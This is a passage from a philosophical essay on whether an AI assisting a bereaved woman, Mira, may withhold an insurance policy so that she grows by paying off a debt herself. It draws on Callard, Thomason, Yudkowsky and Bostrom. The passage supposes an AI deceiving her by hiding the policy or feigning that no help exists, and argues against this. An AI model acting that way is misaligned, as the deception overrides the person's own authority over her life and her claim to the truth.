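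Callard thinks that aspirants need a lot of help, but that the work must remain theirs. When she finished speaking in class, her best teacher would often reply only "Another sentence". She always panicked at first, because she thought she had said everything. The teacher was leaving a difficulty in place, but Callard had come to the class to learn and knew what was being asked of her. She contrasts this with a "parental model" of education, in which adults decide what will be good for the pupil and the pupil needn't understand why. That suits young children, but she thinks it disrespects university students. A teacher may know more about flourishing in general without having the authority to work out what a student's life should mean. An AI that hid the policy for the sake of Mira's growth would be following the parental model, even if its forecast were accurate.

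An AI would also find it hard to identify aspiration from the outside. Thomason notes that someone who takes up yoga may not know whether she is beginning to enjoy it or just telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. If Mira tells everyone at the funeral that she wants to save the yard, she may mean it, or she may be saying what she thinks a good daughter should say. Looking back won't always settle it. Thomason imagines someone who gets up early because it is the only time she can exercise. She eventually becomes a morning person and can explain what is good about being one, though she never set out to become one. Likewise, if Mira works off the debt, she may later describe the three years as a struggle to become who she is, when at the time she was only trying to pay the lenders.

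Callard also assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. The AI can't assume this about Mira, because her later selves disagree about which change is an improvement. Her aspiration can still matter, since it is something she is doing now, and the AI can ask her about it.

### Leaving people something to do

Writers on advanced AI have also worried that it might leave people with too few difficulties. Yudkowsky considered this in his "fun theory" essays, about what would make life worth living in a future with very powerful AI. *Free to Optimize* describes two ways help from a much stronger agent could harm a weaker one. The help might be so strong that good outcomes no longer depend on people's own choices, or people might think it so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength.

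The second problem would affect Mira's trial in the yard, because if she knows she can claim the money at any time, she might never find out how stubborn she can be. The AI could pretend that no help was available and step in only if she was about to fail. Yudkowsky considers this kind of pretence and remarks that it didn't work very well for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he points out that people are allowed to care about what is true as well as how things seem to them. Mira could reasonably object to spending three years in a hardship that was secretly optional, even if she would never find out.

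In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He adds that people are happier when they steer their own lives. Both points count against an AI that removes every obstacle before anyone notices it, and at least as much against one that secretly keeps an obstacle in place for someone's own good.

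In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what could give people purpose in a "solved world", where technology could do everything for them. One possibility he discusses is setting artificial goals, as people do in games. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole but chooses to use a club. Mira could make a similar choice by leaving the insurance money untouched and paying off the debt herself, but only if she knows about the policy.
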